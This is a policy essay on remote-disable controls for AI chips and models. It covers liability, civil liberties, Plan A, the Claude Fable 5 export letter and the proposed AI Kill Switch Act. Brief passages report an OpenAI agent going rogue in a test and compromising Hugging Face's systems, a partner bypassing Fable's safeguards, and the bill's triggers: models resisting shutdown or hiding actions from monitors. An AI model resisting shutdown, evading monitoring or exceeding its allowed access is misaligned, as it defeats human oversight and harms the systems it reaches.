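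A grace period would protect against wrongful shutdowns while giving smugglers little extra use. If a chip kept working for 30 days after an eight-day licence ran out, a smuggler would get at most 38 days of use after the last renewal, or about 2 percent of a five-year working life. The chip would need a permanent record that it had used its grace period, or the smuggler could get another by restarting it. The CrowdStrike recovery and the Intoxalock outage that stranded drivers in March 2026 both took less than 30 days. But a regulator trying to halt a dangerous AI project would also have to wait out the grace period, so a control meant only to stop smuggling can allow a much longer one than a control meant for emergencies.

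A grace period would not help if the checking software crashed. Google handled that problem by making its check fail open, which means that work continues if the check breaks. This carries little risk for Google, because its customers' work runs on machines that it controls. A smuggler, however, would have physical possession of the chip and could try to break the check on purpose.

| Safeguard | Wrongful shutdowns it prevents | What enforcement loses |
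|---|---|---|
| Grace period | Lost connection or unreachable licence server | Smuggled chips run for longer, and an emergency halt takes longer |
| Failing open after an internal error | Crash in the checking software | Anyone who can cause the error escapes the control |
| Local override | Almost any, if staff can act in time | Whoever has the chip can use it too |
| Staged updates that customers schedule | Faulty update reaching every chip | Owners can put off an update that closes a loophole |

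An issuer could make overrides safer by giving each hospital a few single-use codes, each good for a week. That would limit what a smuggler could gain from a stolen code, but hospital staff would have to find the codes during an emergency. After its outage, CrowdStrike began staging its updates and gave customers more control over when they receive them, but a smuggler with that control would never schedule an update.

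### Contracts between large companies

If a company's chips were wrongly shut down, it would first look to its contract with the chipmaker or cloud provider. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike update, is suing CrowdStrike for losses it puts at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer says the contract limits any liability to "single-digit-millions", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Like many business contracts, the contract also excludes indirect losses.

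According to TechTarget, Delta could get past the limit by proving gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let the gross-negligence claim go ahead, based on Delta's allegations that CrowdStrike had barely tested the update and had not released it in stages. The judge also allowed a claim of computer trespass, because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates. A chipmaker that disabled chips through an update the owner had declined might face the same claim. The claim would be much weaker if a statute required the update or the buyer had agreed to it in the contract.

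The case is unresolved, and CrowdStrike said in a June 2026 filing that the two sides were still gathering evidence. It described its settlement offers to other customers as immaterial in size and covered by its insurance. Customers seem to have borne most of the loss, since Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of it. Even insured companies may have to fight for payment. United Airlines' insurer has told a court that it owes nothing because others have already compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

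The company in the middle can also face claims from its own customers. In January 2026 a federal judge let Delta's passengers pursue some claims against the airline, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026), but in May an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by air passengers against CrowdStrike. A cloud company could likewise owe its customers for a shutdown it did not cause and recover little from the chipmaker. The largest cloud companies buy enough chips that they could negotiate better terms, but a hospital renting a few of those chips probably could not.

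### Product liability

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. This suits guns and cars, whose failures injure people, but it suits a halted training run poorly, because American courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law under the economic loss rule. Delta withdrew its product-liability claim, and the judge was not persuaded by its arguments for avoiding that rule.

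A patient injured when a hospital's system stopped would have a better claim in principle, but would still have to show that the shutdown caused the injury. The chipmaker could also blame the cloud company or the hospital for having no backup. No court has decided such a case involving a chip control. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but compensates only individuals, not companies for lost business.

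A manufacturer sued over a wrongful shutdown might argue that it was only obeying the law that required the control. Car law suggests that this defence would not always work. The federal vehicle-safety statute says that meeting a standard does not exempt a carmaker from ordinary liability, although in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that conflicted with a federal standard on airbags. A chip law could allow the defence or rule it out, so chipmakers would probably lobby for protection before accepting a mandate.

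### Claims against the government

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this to movable goods, in that case raisins. But a disabled chip stays with its owner, which makes the shutdown look more like regulation, for which owners seldom win compensation. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the court said that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

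A buyer who knew that a chip needed a licence would have a particularly weak claim, because they would never have owned an unrestricted chip. In 2021 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning against owners of bump stocks, rifle attachments that the government had ordered them to destroy or surrender. The court held that existing machine-gun law had always limited the owners' rights. Chip owners would have a stronger argument if a compulsory firmware update added the lock to chips already in use.

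An accidental shutdown is less likely to count as a taking, because the government did not intend it. The owner could try suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for the negligence of federal employees. The act excludes claims over policy judgements and over the work of independent contractors, which might include a private company that issued licences for the government. It also excludes injuries suffered abroad, where the exported chips would be. Foreign owners could not easily rely on the Fifth Amendment either, since the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Foreign buyers would therefore have the weakest claims against the US government, even though they are the most exposed to a wrongful shutdown.

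| Legal route | Who might pay | Would it cover a wrongly stopped chip? | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Maker or cloud provider | Usually, up to a low limit | Whether a badly tested update is gross negligence |
| Computer trespass | Whoever sent the update or command | Possibly, if the owner had not agreed | Whether a legal mandate defeats the claim |
| Product liability | Maker | Rarely for lost computing; possibly for injury | Whether an injured patient could sue a chipmaker |
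| Taking of property | US government | Possibly for a deliberate order; probably not for an accident | Whether disabling a chip takes it |
| Federal Tort Claims Act | US government | Sometimes, within the United States | Whether licensing decisions are policy judgements |

### Immunity, and the cost of missing a smuggler

Congress can also protect manufacturers from liability, as it did when it shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over the criminal use of their products. No comparable law protects chipmakers, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, gives them a narrower protection. It allows some victims to sue but bars suits under the act for negligently designed hardware, software or firmware. Chip owners could still sue under contract or state law.

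When a control fails to stop a smuggler, there is usually no obvious person to compensate. Someone harmed by an AI system trained on smuggled chips would struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without those chips. The government is more likely to punish the seller. Export law allows fines of up to twice the value of an unlawful sale, or a fixed sum if that is larger, even when the seller did not know it was breaking the rules.

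Chipmakers could be too cautious if they issued the licences, because approving a smuggler could bring a large fine and a congressional hearing, while wrongly refusing a lawful customer would cost them no more than the contract allowed, plus perhaps some future sales. Petrie has the opposite worry, that chipmakers would be too lenient, but this seems more likely with large customers, who could threaten to buy elsewhere. Wrongful refusals would probably affect mostly small or unfamiliar customers. A law could reduce that risk by making the issuer pay a fixed sum for each day it wrongly stopped a chip.

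## Civil liberties and politics: whose objections would return for AI chips

Most people who objected to smart guns and car interlocks owned guns or cars, whereas AI chips usually belong to companies that keep thousands of them in guarded buildings. Opponents of the earlier controls made four civil-liberties objections: people have a right to the product, the control would monitor private conduct, it would punish people without a hearing, and a government would later use it for another purpose. A data-centre company has little claim to a constitutional right to its chips. The other three objections have more force, because a control would also affect the company's customers and the chips' later owners.

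### A right to own the product

Gun owners can cite the Second Amendment, which the Supreme Court relied on in *Heller* when it struck down a rule requiring guns to be kept locked. Nothing in the Constitution protects computers or cars in the same way.

The nearest substitute is the First Amendment, since publishing software can count as speech. American export rules exempt software that its maker has distributed widely, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this exemption reflects First Amendment values. But a court would probably see a lock that applied equally to everything a chip did as a rule about equipment rather than speech. A lock that stopped only certain developers' models would be easier to challenge. Foreign buyers outside the United States could not rely on the Constitution to challenge either kind of lock.

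### Monitoring and customers' data

A location check reveals where a company keeps its equipment, which is commercial information, but it reveals little about anyone's private life. Controls that examine what a chip processes are more intrusive. The proposed guarantee processor could read everything that passes in or out of a chip. On a rented chip, that might include a hospital's patient records or a law firm's drafts, even though these customers neither bought the chip nor agreed to the control.

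Designers could limit the processor to reporting totals, such as how much computing a job used. Customers would still have to trust that nobody has since changed what it reports.

American companies could contest some demands for customers' data. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it gave them no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. A cloud company could make a similar argument about its records, but that would help customers only if the company was willing to fight its regulator.

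### Shutdown before a hearing

Perry complained that, with drunk-driving detection, the government would disable cars without due process. A data-centre company can defend itself much better than a stranded driver, since it has lawyers and can afford a long case. But if its chips ran on licences as short as the eight days in Petrie's example, they might stop before a judge heard the case. The regulator could also let a licence lapse by not replying to a renewal request, which might leave the company with no order to challenge.

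A law could require the issuer to keep renewing licences until a court ruled. A smuggler could then keep chips running by appealing, and a regulator trying to stop a dangerous model would have to wait.

### Plan A and the charge of surveillance

The fear that chip controls would expand was central to a dispute in mid-2026 over Plan A. This is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, for the United States and China to slow the development of AI together. Neither country would trust the other to keep such a deal, so the plan would let each check what the other was doing. Its rules for AI chips are:

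- Chip factories, buyers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers need permission to resell chips.
- Data centres protect themselves against cyber-attack.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and can prove which code they are running.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either country halt their work at any time. Until that is ready, cruder kill switches could do the job.

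Critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia". Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in July with *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He compares the rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose factories and pharmacies also register and submit to inspections. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but they have not produced a police state. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and larger companies own them, so they should be easier to inspect.

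Alexander guesses that the plan would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year. Alexander also estimates that the plan would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. This is a rough guess, since Alexander first put the figures at the 40th and 75th, and a chip expert suggested the 20th and 95th.

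The essay also argues that critics overlook existing monitoring. In January 2026, the Trump administration adopted rules requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and submit chips to outside laboratories for testing, as part of a policy of selling some chips to China. Months before a mass shooting in Canada in February, about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to report the killer's ChatGPT use to the police. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no data, so it could reduce the monitoring of individuals.

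The comparison with medicines works well for registration and inspection but not for the power to halt chips, because no regulator can disable a pill after it has been sold. Under Plan A, China could stop a data centre in Texas, and the American owner could not appeal the decision to an American court. The plan could not easily drop this power, because the deal depends on it for enforcement. Alexander makes a fairly strong case that the plan is not a surveillance state, but disabling chips raises a separate objection about who controls other people's property.

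### Who may compute, and on what

After 2030, Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Alexander accepts that this would be a real loss of freedom, though companies might by then have stopped giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train. The plan would instead require companies to publish their research, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power each.

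Plan A's supporters see this as protection against one company or government using AI to dominate everyone else. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open models but leave out the rules that spread power. This would be easier for a government that had already built a halt function into every chip, because it could enforce the ban on anyone.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers were more worried about home computers. One had built a desktop in 2016 from cheap, old server parts and expected today's AI chips to become affordable in the same way. This reader would accept controls only on machines too powerful to run at home, with a threshold that rose as technology improved. The worry applies strongly to a lock built into the chip, because the lock would remain after a data centre sold the chip. The second owner might be a hobbyist or a small university without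 a lawyer, and would need licences from an issuer with no commercial reason to keep serving old equipment.

Another reader argued that few people have any use for enriched uranium, whereas AI chips are useful for science and are faster versions of processors that billions of people own. One reply was that regulators draw arbitrary lines all the time. American food inspectors, for example, tolerate an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four.

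A critic answered that chipmakers would design products to fall just below any threshold, and that regulators would then keep lowering it. The government did block sales of the H20, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with export rules, but soon relented, so the rules can loosen as well as tighten.

For now, AI chips are very different from home computers. An H100 costs about $40,000, and according to Plan A, training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. But the plan says that if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments might have to cap it or make manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, even without an AI-driven boom. So the critics' fear about home computers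 is based on measures that the plan itself contemplates within about ten years.

It is also unclear how such a redesign would work, since graphics and AI use much of the same arithmetic. One reader had already avoided NVIDIA's graphics cards because the company restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of them. Most readers who defended the plan thought limiting specialised chips would be enough, because training on ordinary graphics cards costs far more.

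### A few companies instead of millions of drivers

Gun and car mandates affected millions of people, who could complain to their representatives, boycott a product or disconnect a device. A disabling control on AI chips would affect a few chip designers, the large cloud companies and foreign buyers, and most voters would never encounter it.

The chip companies can talk to the government directly, so they do not need a mass movement. President Trump invited NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to join a trip to China in May 2026 (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). In September NVIDIA and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Huang argued publicly that keeping American chips out of China only strengthens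 Chinese competitors.

Chipmakers can also influence a mandate because the government depends on them to say what is technically possible. NVIDIA's trade association called chip tracking "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster recalls the company's own representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). NVIDIA never put this in writing.

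Gun makers and NVIDIA both had reason to fear losing customers. American gun owners nearly ruined Smith & Wesson with a boycott after it cooperated with the government. NVIDIA's most distrustful customers were in China. They could also switch to another supplier, but unlike the gun owners, they could not vote in American elections.

### Does public anger decide?

Public anger ended the seat-belt interlock in 1974. But the House has twice refused to defund the drunk-driving mandate, despite widespread warnings about kill switches. The mandate has most likely survived because no sensor has yet stranded a driver.

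New Jersey's smart-gun law shows that a small group can also stop a mandate without broad public support if it can block the one product the mandate depends on.

People would notice a remote-disable control on AI chips only if it interrupted a service they used, and a law that took effect on a fixed date would give opponents no first product to boycott. Opposition from chipmakers and foreign governments is therefore likely to matter more than public anger, at least until the first large outage.

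### The NVIDIA scandal of November 2026

Chipmakers' influence weakened suddenly in November 2026. Huang admitted to an affair, reportedly with an executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company at the centre of the smuggling allegations. US officials suspect the executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Singapore's authorities had questioned her in 2025 but did not find enough evidence to charge her, according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Huang resigned on 12 November. NVIDIA's board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump assured it that he was not a security risk.

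Huang had been one of the best-known opponents of export controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion". Both parties' Senate leaders wanted answers. Fifteen security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to find out whether NVIDIA had "deliberately blinded itself" to smuggling, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that members of both parties called for the Chip Security Act after the reinstatement.

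On 3 December Huang told senators that, regretfully, he believed smugglers were obtaining computers with NVIDIA chips. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said of advanced chips going to China that the "door must be slammed shut" (both remarks from Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

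Chip tracking already had support before the scandal, when a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March. The scandal made it much harder for NVIDIA to argue against the bill, which Scott endorsed on the day of the hearing. Chip controls are also easier to support than a car interlock, because they are justified on national security grounds and do not require voters to change their own habits.

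This pressure has so far been for tracking and sales bans, and has not revived the proposal to disable chips. The administration's policy is also mixed. The Commerce Department has approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, some of whom the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. If Commerce could disable chips remotely, its decisions might depend on trade policy as well as security.

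### How a letter took Claude Fable offline

A government may not need a switch in the chip if it can order a company to disable its AI models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful AI model on the market. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, and within hours it disabled Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide.

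The letter restricted only foreigners' access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order worked through export law:

1. Commerce can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation.
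2. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
3. Commerce treated foreigners' access to the models as an export.
4. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it had to cut off everyone.

According to the law and policy site Just Security, Commerce had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Using one to control access to an AI model was new. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal basis plausible but doubted that remote use of a model counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

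Bloomberg published the letter the day after Rozenshtein's article appeared, and the text raised further doubts. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Commerce's export bureau had also said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. A user who sends Claude a question never sees the model's parameters or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation.

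The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

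A legal-technology company sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June after weeks of negotiation, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

The episode supports two of the civil-liberties objections, even though the target was a large company. Anthropic had no hearing before it lost the use of its main product, and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Commerce also extended its power over exports to control who may use a service. But the episode weakens the case for a switch in the chip, because the letter stopped a model faster than an eight-day licence could, and the chips could still be used for other work.

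The method was still crude. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that an American could have passed the model's answers to a foreigner without breaking the order. Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign staff could keep out researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by law. A bill introduced on 23 July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would create such a process for some emergencies. It would make large AI companies keep the ability to cut off users or shut a model down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The bill would not require changes to chips.

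The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the incidents that would allow an order:

- a model interferes with a lawful shutdown;
- a model hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring system;
- unintended behaviour by a model kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, keep its response proportionate, and report to Congress. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If it did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

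*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) objected that the bill would let the government shut down AI on a whim. That overstates the power, because officials would first have to determine that an incident had occurred, and a court could review the order. But the last item on the list is very broad, because AI models often do things their developers did not intend, and the bill sets no minimum level of harm for an unintended goal.

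The bill might also not have covered the two events that made it topical. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Lieu and Moran announced it days after OpenAI said one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, though officials could argue that the agent had left the test once it reached another company's computers. The other event, the weakness in Fable's safeguards, would probably not have qualified, because it concerned what users could make the model do and had caused no known disaster.

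### Chips and companies beyond the reach of an order

Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that controlling powerful models through orders to their developers requires those developers to be under American jurisdiction and to cooperate. Chinese developers meet neither condition. An order also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

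The AI Kill Switch Act would also leave out some American models. It covers only companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from such technology, unless the department changes the definition. The act might not cover a company that kept its most dangerous model for internal use.

| Method | Who has to act | Speed | Chance to object | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
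| Export-control letter | The company running the model | Hours in June 2026 | Negotiation or a lawsuit, after the shutdown | Foreign developers and downloaded models |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Large companies that offer models to others | As soon as practicable | Reconsideration and an appeal, after the shutdown | The same, plus some models for internal use |
| Chip licensing (proposed) | Nobody, because the chip stops itself | About eight days in Petrie's example | Depends on the law | Chips without the lock |

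Officials may not know whom to send an order to when chips have been smuggled. In future, a switch in the chip could let them disable it anyway, but only if the manufacturer installed the switch before smugglers got the chip.

Lawful foreign buyers are an intermediate case. The United States cannot order a company in Malaysia to stop a model as easily as it stopped Anthropic, but it can threaten to block further chip sales to the company. That threat needs no special hardware, but it is too slow for an emergency and has little effect on a buyer that already has all the chips it needs.
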